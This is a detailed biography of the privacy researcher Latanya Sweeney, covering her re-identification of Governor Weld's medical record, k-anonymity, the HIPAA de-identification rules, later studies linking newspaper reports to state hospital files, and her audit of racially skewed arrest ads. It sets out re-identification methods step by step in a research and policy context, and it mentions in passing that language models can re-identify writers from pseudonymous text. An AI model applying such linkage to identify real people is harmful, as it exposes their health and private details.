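# Latanya Sweeney: A Professional Biography

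## Education and the re-identification of a governor's medical record

Latanya Sweeney is an American computer scientist who studies data privacy and the social effects of technology. She is best known for tracing supposedly anonymous records back to the people they describe, and for an early study of racial bias in online advertising. She taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 1998 to 2011 and then at Harvard, where she directed the Data Privacy Lab. She also served as chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission. She first became known for identifying the Massachusetts governor's record in a file of medical records without names while she was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

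### Education

Sweeney graduated from Dana Hall School in Wellesley, Massachusetts, in 1977 and gave the valedictory speech. According to *Research Accomplishments of Latanya Sweeney, Ph.D.*, a 2009 profile on her own website, she had always wanted to be a mathematician, and she encountered her first computer at Dana Hall. She then studied electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, but left before earning a degree and founded a company.

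Sweeney's *Curriculum Vitae* of February 1998 covers the years in between. From 1980 to 1982 she worked in MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, building and supporting Lisp machines, computers designed to run the programming language Lisp. From 1981 to 1991 she owned and ran CESS Computers, which sold retail and custom software services. There, some years before she began to study how to protect people from profiling, she built a program that tracked charity donors' giving history, created a psychological profile of each donor, and tailored the wording and timing of appeals to that profile. More than 30 non-profit organisations used it, including Greenpeace.

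Sweeney earned money in business but had nowhere to publish what she had made. "The only way to get it was to go back to school," she told *Ms.* magazine, as quoted in Wikipedia's article *Latanya Sweeney*. She completed a Bachelor of Liberal Arts (ALB) in computer science, summa cum laude, through Harvard's Extension School in 1995. She earned a master's degree from MIT in 1997 for a program that learns spelling rules and generates similar-sounding spellings. In 2001 she completed her PhD under the computer scientist Hal Abelson, becoming the first Black woman to earn a PhD in computer science from MIT. Her doctoral thesis is titled *Computational Disclosure Control: A Primer on Data Privacy Protection*, though some biographies still give "Theory and Practice", the subtitle she was using in 1998.

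### Finding William Weld

Sweeney has said the project began with an argument with an ethicist, who told her that computers were evil and would one day collect every piece of data about everybody. She wanted to prove the opposite, as Chief Healthcare Executive reported in *Latanya Sweeney Fights for Data Privacy, One State at a Time*.

The data came from the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees. The commission held records on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred fields for each medical encounter. Sweeney (2002) wrote in *k-anonymity* that the commission gave a copy of the data to researchers and sold another to industry because it believed the data were anonymous. It had de-identified the file by removing names, addresses and other direct identifiers, but had left in each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit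 ZIP code.

A piece of mental arithmetic made her doubt that this was enough. There are 365 birthdays, two sexes and about 78 years of life, which multiply to 56,940 combinations, while the average five-digit ZIP code had only about 25,000 residents. Many people ought therefore to have a combination to themselves. To test the idea, Sweeney recalled in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, an article of 2015, she needed one real person to look up. William Weld was governor at the time, and his birth date and his home address in Cambridge were public. The search went like this:

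1. She bought the Cambridge voter list for $20, on two diskettes. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters.
2. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date.
3. Three of those six were men.
4. Only one of the three, Weld himself, lived in his ZIP code.
5. In the insurance file, exactly one patient had that same birth date, sex and ZIP code. The record gave diagnoses, procedures and medications.

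Putting a name back on a de-identified record in this way is called re-identification. The three facts Sweeney used form a quasi-identifier, a combination of details that can single out a person even though no single detail names anyone. According to the law professor Paul Ohm, whose 2010 retelling made the story famous, Sweeney then sent the records to the governor's office.

By Sweeney's account, more than 20 academic publications rejected the Weld example and the related population analyses. Computer science journals would not publish a re-identification experiment unless the paper also offered a technical remedy, and health policy journals feared that such papers would make data sharing harder.

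Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, sharply criticized the experiment in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012). He pointed out that the voter list covered only about 55 percent of the city's population, so the medical record could have belonged to a man missing from the list who shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62 percent, and Barth-Jones put the plausible range at 62 to 66 percent.

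That range looks too low because it counts all the other men of Weld's age as possible matches, although the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. By Barth-Jones's own figure, 35 percent of the city's adults were unregistered. If the same was true of men Weld's age, about 60 possible matches remain, and the chance that none of them shared his birthday is roughly 85 percent. The objection still holds, but in a weaker form, because the match is likely rather than certain.

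Weld's fame is the bigger difficulty. He collapsed on stage at a college graduation on May 18, 1996, and newspapers reported the hospital that admitted him, the tests he had, and his discharge the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. (The report of Sweeney's speech calls the collapse a heart attack.) Anyone could have confirmed his record from the press coverage without a voter list. Someone trying to identify a randomly chosen person's record would usually not know whether that person was a state employee, had been in hospital, or was registered to vote.

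In her 2015 article, Sweeney responded to some critics, notably the law professor Jane Yakowitz, whom she accused of distorting earlier re-identifications. Her better answer to the charge that Weld was untypical is an experiment in the same article, in which she used newspaper stories about road accidents and assaults to match ordinary patients in Washington State to their hospital records. Press coverage made Weld easy to find, but newspapers also report ordinary people's hospital visits.

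### How many Americans are unique

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated that 87 percent of the U.S. population, 216 million of 248 million people, were likely to be unique by birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The figure was 53 percent using town instead of ZIP code, and 18 percent using county.

No public table lists everyone's birth date, so she used 1990 census counts of the residents of each ZIP code in eight age bands. For each band, she calculated the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. The band from 19 to 24 spans six years, which gives 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than that many residents in the band, she counted them all as likely to be unique; otherwise, she counted none. The ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24, so she counted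 none of them as likely to be unique.

Philippe Golle, of the Palo Alto Research Center, got a much lower number than Sweeney's. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle 2006) put the unique share at 63 percent for the 2000 census and 61 percent for 1990. Golle had counts by sex and single year of age for each ZIP code area, and he assumed that births fall evenly over the year. If *n* people of one sex and age live in an area, the expected number who share a birthday with none of the others is then *n* × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. At county level, his figure of 14.8 percent was fairly close to Sweeney's.

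Golle could not explain the gap at ZIP code level because he lacked details of her method, but he suspected that the 1990 census gave only coarse age data by ZIP code. Her counting rule probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Even when there are at least as many combinations as people, some people will usually share one, just as two people in a small classroom often share a birthday. If an age band holds exactly as many people as there are combinations, Sweeney's rule counts all of them as unique, although only about 37 percent would be if people were spread randomly across the combinations. The 87 percent figure is therefore better treated as an upper estimate, and Golle's figure is safer to cite. His figure still covers most of the population, and many of the rest share their combination with only a few others.

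### k-anonymity

Sweeney proposed k-anonymity to make the link ambiguous. A table is k-anonymous if each combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows, so anyone who links it to a voter list finds at least k candidate records for each person they match. The data holder achieves this by generalising values (replacing a full birth date with the year, or the last digit of a ZIP code with a star) and suppressing rows whose combinations still appear fewer than k times.

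The rows below come from the example tables in her 2000 and 2002 papers. The quasi-identifier consists of race, birth date, sex and ZIP code, and k is 2.

| Before | After | Medical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 20 Sept 1965, male, 02141 | Black, 1965, male, 0214* | short of breath |
| Black, 14 Feb 1965, male, 02141 | Black, 1965, male, 0214* | chest pain |
| Black, 23 Oct 1965, female, 02138 | Black, 1965, female, 0213* | hypertension |
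| Black, 24 Aug 1965, female, 02138 | Black, 1965, female, 0213* | hypertension |
| White, 15 March 1965, female, 02139 | (row left out) | hypertension |
| White, 13 Feb 1967, male, 02138 | White, 1967, male, 0213* | chest pain |
| White, 21 March 1967, male, 02138 | White, 1967, male, 0213* | chest pain |

Every row in the table is unique before the change, and each remaining row matches another afterwards. The 2002 version of the table omits the one white woman, whose row has no match.

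The table can still reveal a patient's diagnosis. Someone who knows that a neighbour is in the data, and that she is a Black woman born in 1965 whose ZIP code begins 0213, would find two matching records. They couldn't tell which is hers, but both patients have hypertension, so they would learn her diagnosis. The two white men born in 1967 also share a diagnosis. A larger k does not prevent this by itself, because a group of fifty people with the same diagnosis reveals it too. Computer scientists later named this a homogeneity attack and proposed ℓ-diversity, a stricter rule that also requires variety in the sensitive values within each group.

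Sweeney knew that k-anonymity had limits, though she concentrated on different ones. In *Computational Disclosure Control* (2001), she worked through attacks that exploit the order of the rows or combine several releases of the same data. She stated openly that the method also assumes the data holder can tell which fields an outsider might link to other data. She wrote that contracts and policies have to help when the data holder gets this wrong.

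Barth-Jones also objected that k-anonymity distorts the relationships between variables that medical researchers want to study, often without their noticing. In her thesis, Sweeney found that Datafly II, her program for generalising and suppressing values, could protect data more than necessary, which partly supports his objection. She offered another algorithm, k-Similar, to reach the required k with as little distortion as possible.

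Sweeney developed k-anonymity with the Italian computer scientist Pierangela Samarati, whose name comes first on both of their joint 1998 papers in the Data Privacy Lab's publication list. Samarati published a version alone in 2001. In a footnote to her better-known 2002 paper, Sweeney acknowledges that it amends and expands one of the joint papers. Yet a list of Sweeney's inventions, reproduced on the University at Buffalo's page *Latanya Sweeney*, dates k-anonymity to 1997 and names no co-inventor, although it names collaborators on other entries.

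The *Long Bio* on Latanya Sweeney's website claims that she "pioneered the field known as data privacy". Government statisticians had worked on the same problem for decades, calling it statistical disclosure control. One of them, Tore Dalenius, coined the term "quasi-identifier", as Sweeney notes. The Social Security Administration already required that any group identifiable by a combination of characteristics in its public files contain at least five people, a minimum that is recognisably the precursor of the k in k-anonymity. In *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality* (1997), Sweeney discussed that rule and argued that medical data needed a much larger minimum.

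Sweeney wanted a new approach because statisticians often protected data by adding random noise, which keeps the totals roughly right but can ruin the individual records. By the late 1990s, hospitals, insurers and companies wanted those records. Her thesis title adds "computational" to the statisticians' term "disclosure control", which fairly describes her contribution. She brought an existing problem into computer science and gave legislators a memorable example of it.

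### The HIPAA Privacy Rule

The re-identification was well timed. Congress had passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996, and the Department of Health and Human Services was drafting what became the HIPAA Privacy Rule, a federal regulation on medical records. Officials had to decide what a hospital or insurer must remove from records before it could treat them as de-identified and share them freely.

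They cited as evidence a small table in the 1997 paper, in which Sweeney had counted how many people on the Cambridge voter list were unique. Twelve percent of voters had a unique birth date. The share rose to 29 percent when birth date was combined with sex, 69 percent with five-digit ZIP code, and 97 percent with the full nine-digit postal code. When the department published its proposed rule in November 1999, it relied on the 97 percent figure and called the source a "1997 MIT study". Commenters complained that the proposal was too strict. In the final rule of December 2000, officials answered that they "remain convinced by the evidence found in the MIT study". Barth-Jones quotes this passage as proof of Sweeney's influence, although he disputes the evidence.

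Under the rule's "safe harbor" method, a data holder must cut birth dates down to the year and ZIP codes down to the first three digits, and must blank out those three digits where the area has 20,000 people or fewer. The department explained in the Federal Register (2000) that it had based this threshold on Census Bureau studies, not on Sweeney's work. The studies found that with six demographic variables, enlarging an area beyond about 20,000 people did little more to reduce the share of unique records. Sweeney's work did persuade officials that birth dates and ZIP codes were a privacy risk, so the American Medical Informatics Association's description of her, in its *Historic ACMI Biography*, as "influential in crafting" these provisions seems about right.

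The change made her original attack unworkable. Barth-Jones calculated that under the safe harbor method, Weld would share his year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code with 7,299 other people. Sweeney told a federal advisory group in 2007 that only 0.04 percent of Americans would have a unique combination of those three facts.

Barth-Jones and Sweeney disagree about how reassuring this is. Barth-Jones cites a 2011 federal test in which a team tried to identify the patients in about 15,000 records de-identified under the HIPAA rule and got two right. In her 2015 article, Sweeney objected that research of this kind repeats the Weld experiment on data that officials had redacted specifically to defeat it, and so reveals little about other methods of attack. She also pointed out that the rule does not bind states when they collect and distribute hospital data. Of the 33 states that were sharing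 or selling such data, only three met the HIPAA standard.

Free text is another gap. When commenters worried in 2000 about names buried in long text fields, the department replied that such fields had "little or no value" in de-identified data and that data holders would remove the fields anyway. Researchers now want the text itself, and studies published in 2026 found that large language models can re-identify some people from what they have written, without linking to a table of birth dates. The models extract clues about a writer's job, town and interests from pseudonymous posts or interview transcripts, search for people who fit, and compare the candidates. This work used to take a skilled investigator hours.

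## The Data Privacy Lab at Carnegie Mellon and Harvard

Sweeney began teaching at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1998, three years before she finished her PhD. In 2001 she founded a research group there to study how to share records about people without exposing them, the problem that the Weld case had raised. The group was first called the Laboratory for International Data Privacy, and later the Data Privacy Lab.

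### Posts and dates

According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Mission Statement*, the lab started in the Heinz School of Public Policy, then moved to the School of Computer Science in 2002 and to Harvard in 2011. Sweeney was still an associate professor in 2006, but by the fall of 2009 her website listed her as Distinguished Career Professor of Computer Science, Technology and Policy. While an associate professor, she was also a Martin Luther King visiting professor at MIT, where she helped her former supervisor Hal Abelson with his course on ethics and law on the internet.

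Accounts of her move to Harvard seem to conflict. The Harvard Crimson (2016) reported that she taught at Carnegie Mellon before serving as a visiting professor of computer science at Harvard from 2008 to 2012, but according to her own biography, she taught at Carnegie Mellon until 2011. The two posts probably overlapped, since the 2009 profile, from the middle of her Harvard visit, still gives her Carnegie Mellon title.

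### Expose, then improve

Sweeney wants researchers to publish ways of breaking privacy protections, so that others build better protections, which researchers then attack. Her model is encryption, which became strong because people kept publishing attacks on the leading schemes. The comparison slightly favors her argument, because a bank can replace a broken cipher but a state cannot recall a hospital file from everyone who has bought it. The lab therefore had good reason to offer a remedy with each demonstration, as it usually did.

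### Identity Angel

In the early 2000s many Americans put their Social Security numbers on their résumés, and many résumés were on the open web. Anyone who had a person's name, address, birth date and Social Security number could apply for a credit card in that person's name. In *Protecting Job Seekers from Identity Theft*, Sweeney (2006) described Identity Angel, a program that tried to find such résumés before thieves did and warned their owners.

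Identity Angel ran Google searches on words such as "resume" and "SSN", then kept only pages laid out like a résumé, with headings and bulleted items instead of paragraphs. It found birth dates, email addresses and Social Security numbers by their usual formats. Sweeney had used the same technique in 1996 in Scrub, a program that found and replaced names and other identifying details in doctors' notes. Another of the lab's tools, SSNwatch, checked that each nine-digit number was a Social Security number. Identity Angel then emailed the résumé's owner.

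In December 2003 the program found 150 résumés among the first 2,000 pages it examined, and 140 of them contained a complete Social Security number. Sweeney's team sent one email to each of the 105 people whose résumé included both this number and an email address.

It is unclear how many of them acted on it. The article reports that 102 numbers were gone a year later and calls this 68 percent, which is the share of all 150 résumés, including those whose owners got no email. A poster by Sweeney gives 71, which is 68 percent of the 105 people who did get one. Identity Angel began emailing people on a larger scale on August 9, 2006, the day Sweeney discussed it in a New Hampshire Public Radio interview, *Your E-Mail May Be Touched by 'Identity Angel'* (2006). According to *Public Education* on Sweeney's website, it found more than 10,000 numbers over three runs and tried to email about 3,000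 people, and about 2,000 numbers disappeared within a month. These results fit the poster's figure better than the article's.

Sweeney had no comparison group that received no warning. Some people would have taken their résumés down anyway as they found jobs, especially over a whole year, so the removals within a month are better evidence that the emails worked.

### Hiding faces from recognition software

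Television producers hide a face by covering the eyes with a bar or pixelating the image. Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003), in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, tested whether such methods also prevent software from recognizing the face. They used photographs from a US Army collection and Eigenfaces, a standard face recognition program of the time. In one test, the program compared disguised faces with ordinary photographs. In another, they first applied the same disguise to the ordinary photographs and retrained the program on them, as an attacker could.

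| Disguise | Faces recognised from ordinary photographs | Faces recognised after the attacker copied the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Bar over the eyes | 2% | 100% |
| Eyes and nose covered | 1% | 100% |
| Coarse squares (pixelation) | 99% | 100% |
| Whole face blacked out | 0% | 0% |

Pixelation did almost nothing to protect privacy, and the masks worked only against an attacker who did not try to get around them. Blacking out the face was safe but left nothing to study.

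The team's alternative, k-Same, applies k-anonymity to pictures. The program picks a face, groups it with the most similar faces to make a set of k, and replaces each one with the group's pixel-by-pixel average. Because k people share one picture, even perfect recognition software can be right at most one time in k. In tests with k between 2 and 100, Eigenfaces stayed below that limit. The averaged picture still looks like a face and keeps some of the original features.

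The guarantee depends on the collection having only one picture of each person, but surveillance video contains thousands. If the program averages a woman's face with one group of people in one frame and a different group in the next, a viewer who can link the frames can look for the person common to both groups. k-Same therefore solved the problem for a set of portraits, but video needed further work.

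### The Personal Genome Project

The Personal Genome Project, founded by the Harvard geneticist George Church, publishes volunteers' DNA and medical histories online. Each profile has a code number instead of a name, but many volunteers had also entered their birth date, sex and full ZIP code, the combination Sweeney had used to identify Weld.

Two Harvard students, Akua Abu and Julia Winn, first put names to profiles in class projects for a course that Sweeney taught with a colleague. *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name* (Sweeney, Abu and Winn, 2013) covered all 1,130 profiles that were public in September 2011, of which 579 gave a birth date, gender and ZIP code. The team found 130 names using voter records from a data broker and 156 using a public records website, with many names in common. They found another 103 names in the volunteers' own files. Some volunteers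 had uploaded compressed DNA files that opened to show their name in the filename. Altogether the team named 241 of the 579 profiles, or 42 percent. Project staff checked the list and found 84 percent of the names correct, or up to 97 percent counting nicknames.

In a post excerpted by the blogger Dissent (2013) in *Reporting Fail*, the law professor Jane Yakowitz objected to the press coverage. She wrote that readers of a *Forbes* article would wrongly assume the team had identified people from their DNA and had taken a random sample. Her complaint about *Forbes* is fair, but the paper itself states that the method relied on demographics, not DNA. The team named 21 percent of all 1,130 profiles.

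Without the filenames, the two linking methods yielded about 212 names, or 37 percent of the 579. That is well below Golle's estimate of 63 percent for the whole population. The team estimated that the voter data covered 72 percent of registered voters, and some volunteers had moved since filling in their profiles.

The lab offered the volunteers two tools. One was a website, aboutmyinfo.org, where anyone could check how unusual their own combination was. The other was an editor that shortened the birth date in a volunteer's health record to the year or removed it.

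The project had invited the demonstration for a conference in Boston in April 2013 and had never promised anonymity. Its study guide for applicants quoted Sweeney's 87 percent figure. But the Personal Genome Project (2013) worried that the editing tools might give volunteers a false sense of privacy. Earlier that year, the geneticist Melissa Gymrek and colleagues had inferred men's surnames by comparing their Y chromosomes with entries in ancestry databases, and then identified individuals and families. The project advised anyone worried about being identified to reconsider taking part.

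The project was right that shortening a ZIP code cannot anonymise a genome. Still, Gymrek's method of tracing surnames through DNA also needed other public facts about each person. Looking up a birth date is much easier than tracing a surname, so the tools blocked the easiest way to identify someone.

The Harvard Personal Genome Project made its data look less anonymous in December 2014 by letting volunteers display their real names, an option it announced in *PGP Harvard updates including a new real name option* (2014).

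### Hospital records in Washington State

Washington State sold, for $50, a file of nearly every hospital stay in 2011, with 648,384 records and no names. The patients had not volunteered to be included, and most probably did not know that the data existed. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether someone who knew roughly when and why a person had gone to hospital could find that person's record.

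She took that knowledge from newspapers. She searched for 2011 stories about people in hospital and found 81 suitable patients, mostly victims of road accidents and assaults. She got their birth dates and ZIP codes from a public records service. The hospital file left out admission dates, but it gave the month of discharge and the length of stay, which narrow the admission to about a month. For instance, a patient who left in October after six days must have arrived between September 25 and October 25. The diagnosis codes narrowed the search much further, since only 5,232 records had a code for a motor vehicle accident and only 1,612 had one for assault.

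Her program accepted a match only if exactly one record fit. It found one for 35 of the 81 patients, or 43 percent. Another 21 patients matched two or more records, and 25 matched none. Ten of the 35 records contained details the newspaper would not have known, such as drug dependency or venereal disease. Sweeney also gave a temporary office worker with no training in computing or medicine five cases that the program had missed, and the worker solved all five in two days.

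A Bloomberg reporter reached eight of the patients by phone, and all eight confirmed that the record was theirs. The summary of Sweeney's 2015 version incorrectly states that an independent third party verified all the matches. The eight confirmations are good evidence, but the sample is small. Even if only 69 percent of the matches were right, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all eight were correct.

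Washington quickly suspended distribution and then required buyers to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as Health Data Management's *States Review Rules After Patients Identified Via Health Records*. It later set up three levels of access. Anyone can download summary tables, and anyone who pays $50 and signs an agreement can have a redacted file. Only applicants who pass a review get the full detail. California tightened its rules too, but the other 28 states that shared data less carefully than the HIPAA standard changed nothing.

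Some of those states believed that Washington had been unusually exposed because it gave patients' ages in months. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, a later study by Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, including Sweeney, repeated the experiment in Maine and Vermont, which did not give ages in months. The researchers found exactly one matching record for 69 of 244 people named in Maine newspapers (28 percent) and for 16 of 47 in Vermont (34 percent). When they cut the data down to the HIPAA safe harbor standard, eight matches remained in Maine (about 3 percent) and five in Vermont (about 11 percent).

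These rates are far higher than the rate in the federal test, which identified two patients among some 15,000 records. But that test measured successes as a share of all records in the file, while the newspaper studies began with people already known to have been in hospital. The newspaper figures are more relevant to someone whose employer or neighbour knows about the accident, while the federal figure is more relevant to a patient picked at random.

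Yoo and colleagues also criticised agreements that forbid buyers to re-identify patients. They argued that such agreements silence researchers who would report a weakness, while a company with a financial motive can link the data in private.

### Evidence and advice to government

In her best-known court case, Sweeney was the expert witness for the Illinois Department of Public Health, which lost. In 1997 the *Southern Illinoisan*, a newspaper in Carbondale, asked the department for the cancer type, ZIP code and diagnosis date of every case of neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, in the state's cancer registry. The department refused. Illinois law, as reproduced by Justia, keeps confidential any group of facts that "tends to lead to the identity" of a patient in the registry. Sweeney used the three facts to identify most of the children.

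The newspaper won at trial and on appeal, and on February 2, 2006 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the department must release the data. The judges held that the general public could not do what Sweeney had done, according to the press freedom group RCFP (2006). In a later account, Sweeney said that the court praised her skill and sealed her method, which stopped her from publishing it, but she did not mention that the department lost.

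The ruling depends on whose abilities count. If the test is what an ordinary reader could do, an expert's success proves little, so Sweeney's work helped the department less if the court attributed it to her skill. The Washington experiment gives some reason to doubt the court's confidence because an untrained temp succeeded there, although Sweeney had given the temp a set of candidate records to start from.

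Sweeney also testified before the European Commission and a privacy committee of the US Department of Homeland Security, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's profile *Latanya Sweeney*. The profile adds that her work won praise in an official review of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of personal records for signs of terrorism.

In 2009, after a national search, the Government Accountability Office appointed Sweeney to the privacy and security seat on the federal Health Information Technology Policy Committee. That year's economic stimulus law funded payments to doctors and hospitals for adopting and exchanging electronic records. Sweeney wanted engineers to build in privacy before the rules were set, arguing that "one technology design decision can ease numerous policy decisions". Four years later, in the Washington paper, she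 warned that the new exchanges would share much more about each patient than the state files did, and less openly.

### Honours

Sweeney won awards at the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) in 1996 and 1997, as a graduate student, for her work on removing identifying details from medical text. The American College of Medical Informatics elected her a fellow in 2006. According to her biography on AMIA's website, the college chose her for her "vision and analytic approach" to data privacy and the international reputation it had earned her.

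She also holds the American Psychiatric Association's Privacy Advocacy Award and the Louis D. Brandeis Privacy Award from the campaign group Patient Privacy Rights. Her biographies give no year or reason for either. The psychiatric association's award probably dates from before the fall of 2009, since a profile that still calls her an associate professor mentions an honour from the association. In the Washington paper, Sweeney thanked Deborah Peel of Patient Privacy Rights for inspiring the study.

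## Online advertising, the Federal Trade Commission and Technology Science

After moving to Harvard, Sweeney began to study how automated systems treat people as well as what data reveals about them. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), her best-known work on such systems, began by accident.

### Names and arrest ads

In 2012, the journalist Adam Tanner was in Sweeney's office and typed her name into a search engine to find one of her old papers. An ad appeared that read "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" The advertiser was Instant Checkmate, which sells background reports. Sweeney had no arrest record, and when she paid the fee, she found that the company had none for anyone else with her name. When they searched for Tanner, who is white, the same company's ad did not mention arrests. They tried more names for hours, and Tanner decided that the arrest ads were appearing for Black-sounding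 names. Sweeney later wrote that she did not believe him, but nothing she tried refuted his guess.

To test it properly, Sweeney needed first names that indicate race, which she took from two earlier studies of birth records. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had used Massachusetts births to pick names for fictitious résumés, and found that white names drew 50 percent more callbacks than Black names on otherwise identical résumés. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt had used 16 million California births. Both pairs picked names that were far more common among babies of one race than the other. Sweeney added Latanya and Latisha, bringing the total to 63 first names, and later dropped Diamond because searches for it rarely found people.

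The ads appeared only when a search matched a first and last name that the advertiser had bid on, so she also needed the full names of real people. She collected 2,184 full names by searching for each first name alongside a degree such as "PhD" or "MBA", and by using PeekYou, a website that finds people's social media accounts. Among the people whose photographs she could find, 88 percent of those with Black-identifying names appeared to be Black, and 96 percent of those with white-identifying names appeared to be white.

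Between September 24 and October 23, 2012, she searched for every name on google.com and again on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads. The searches produced 5,337 ads, and 78 percent of them were for public records about the person named. Instant Checkmate placed more ads than any other company, and on reuters.com it was the only seller of public records to use the word "arrest".

| Website | Type of first name | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest | Share |
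|---|---|---|---|---|
| reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| reuters.com | White-identifying | 638 | 308 | 48% |
| google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 | 92% |
| google.com | White-identifying | 66 | 53 | 80% |

Sweeney used a chi-square test, which measures how often a gap this large would turn up if the type of name made no difference. For reuters.com the statistic was 14.32, which would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. For google.com it was 7.71, which would occur by chance less than once in a hundred. Press reports repeated her finding that a Black-identifying name was "25% more likely" to get an arrest ad on reuters.com. The 25% is the relative difference between 60 and 48 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points.

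The test treats every ad as an independent observation, but ads for people with the same first name tended to be alike. Among white-identifying names on reuters.com, Dustin got arrest ads 81 percent of the time and Jill 23 percent. Sweeney's own first name got them 42 percent of the time, less than the average for white-identifying names. A more cautious test, which counts each first name once, gives an average arrest-ad share of 59 percent for the 31 Black-identifying names and 47 percent for the 31 white-identifying ones. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 200 times. This still supports the finding, but less strongly than Sweeney's figure implies.

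Sweeney's method of collecting the ads may also be flawed. She searched for most of the names by hand and used software for the other 812, but did not specify which. The 15 white-identifying names that came only from Fryer and Levitt's list account for exactly 812 full names, so she probably used the software only for white-identifying names. Searches for those names produced only three Instant Checkmate ads on google.com, which may partly explain why white-identifying names got so few ads there. The software searches do not explain the result on reuters.com, where excluding those 812 names lowers the white share from 48 to 45 percent and widens the gap.

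She also applied the 80 percent rule that US officials use to spot possible discrimination in hiring. She compared how often each group got a neutral ad. The ratio was 77 percent on reuters.com and 40 percent on google.com, both below the threshold. If she had compared arrest ads instead, the ratios would have been 81 and 88 percent, both above it. The chi-square result does not depend on this choice, so it is better evidence.

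### Who was responsible

The ads did not match actual arrest records. Sweeney searched for three women named Jill and got neutral ads for all of them, although Instant Checkmate's database had arrest records under all three names. She suggested several other explanations for the ads.

The advertiser might have supplied arrest ads mainly for Black-identifying names. Or it might have supplied the same texts for all names, and the public's clicks might have produced the difference. Google let an advertiser submit several texts for one search. Its system showed them equally often at first, then gave more weight to whichever text drew the most clicks. If people clicked on arrest ads more often when the name sounded Black, the system would show those ads more often for such names. Sweeney also wondered whether Google's method of storing ads for quick delivery favored texts it had already loaded.

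She could not tell these causes apart because she saw only the ads that appeared, not which texts Instant Checkmate had submitted for each name or how often people had clicked on each one. Only the companies had that information.

Instant Checkmate's founders told Sweeney in a conference call that they had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, not first names. In MIT Technology Review's *Racism is Poisoning Online Ad Delivery, Says Harvard Professor* (2013), the company added that it had no technology for connecting a name with a race. Google replied that it "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers choose their own keywords. It gave the same statement for the BBC's *Google searches expose racial bias, says study of names*.

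Both denials could be true if the public's clicks caused the pattern. The point about last names does not rule out a racial pattern, because some surnames are also much more common among Black Americans than white Americans. But few people search for any particular private individual, so for clicks to explain the pattern, Google's system would have needed to apply what it learned from clicks on one name to similar names. Sweeney did not test whether it did.

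She published despite legal threats and thanked Harvard's lawyers in her acknowledgements for making that possible. She also disclosed that a gift from Google had helped fund the work. By March 25, 2013, the ads had disappeared from reuters.com, though they still appeared on other sites.

In a version published that May, she proposed a remedy that would work no matter who was to blame. The ad exchange would keep checking whether negative ads disproportionately affected a protected group, and would show them less often if they did. This would make the ads fairer between groups but not necessarily less harmful, since arrest ads could still appear for everyone as long as the rates were similar.

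Sweeney later told the Harvard Kennedy School magazine that she had shown Google's network delivering ads "in violation of the Civil Rights Act". This was a stronger claim than she made in 2013, when she wrote that the part of the act covering employment would apply only if someone had an arrest record and could prove that an employer had used the ad. Her 2013 account is more reliable, because the study contains no evidence about what any employer did.

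### The claim about algorithmic fairness

According to Sweeney's website, the study "ignited the new research area known as algorithmic fairness", which examines whether automated systems treat groups of people differently and how to correct those that do. The study was influential, but the field existed before it.

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had already distinguished bias that comes from society, bias that comes from technical limits, and bias that emerges when people use a system in a setting its designers did not expect. Of the causes Sweeney suspected, prejudiced clicks would be bias from society, and a quirk of ad storage would be technical bias.

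The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors went on to give fairness a mathematical definition in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which they posted in 2011 and presented at a conference in 2012. They required a system to treat similar people similarly. For any two people *x* and *y*, the condition is

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities with which the system gives *x* each possible outcome, *D* measures how far apart two such sets are, and *d* measures how different the two people are for the given task. For instance, if two people are nearly alike as credit risks, they must have nearly the same chance of seeing a good credit card offer. Agreeing on *d* is the hard part, because someone has to decide which differences between people should count. Dwork and her co-authors used online advertising as their running example, a year before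 Sweeney's study was published.

Sweeney knew about this research. In the 2013 paper she wrote that Dwork and her colleagues "have already been working on algorithms that assure racial fairness", which is hard to reconcile with the claim on her website. She was also not the first to look for racial profiling in Google's ads. HuffPost's *Racial and Economic Profiling in Google Ads* (2011) describes a small experiment whose author warned that the sample could not settle the question and urged public agencies to run larger experiments.

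Sweeney ran that larger test. Friedman and Nissenbaum had analyzed how bias arises, and Dwork's group had defined what a fair system would do. Sweeney measured a racial difference in a commercial system that millions of people used, without help from the company that ran it. Researchers now call this kind of study an algorithm audit, and hers is one of the best-known early examples.

### Chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission

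In November 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that protects consumers and promotes competition, announced that Sweeney would become its Chief Technologist in January 2014. The job was advisory, although her own biographies call it "Chief Technology Officer", a title that suggests running an organization's technology. Edith Ramirez, who chaired the commission, praised her "groundbreaking work" on making consumer information anonymous.

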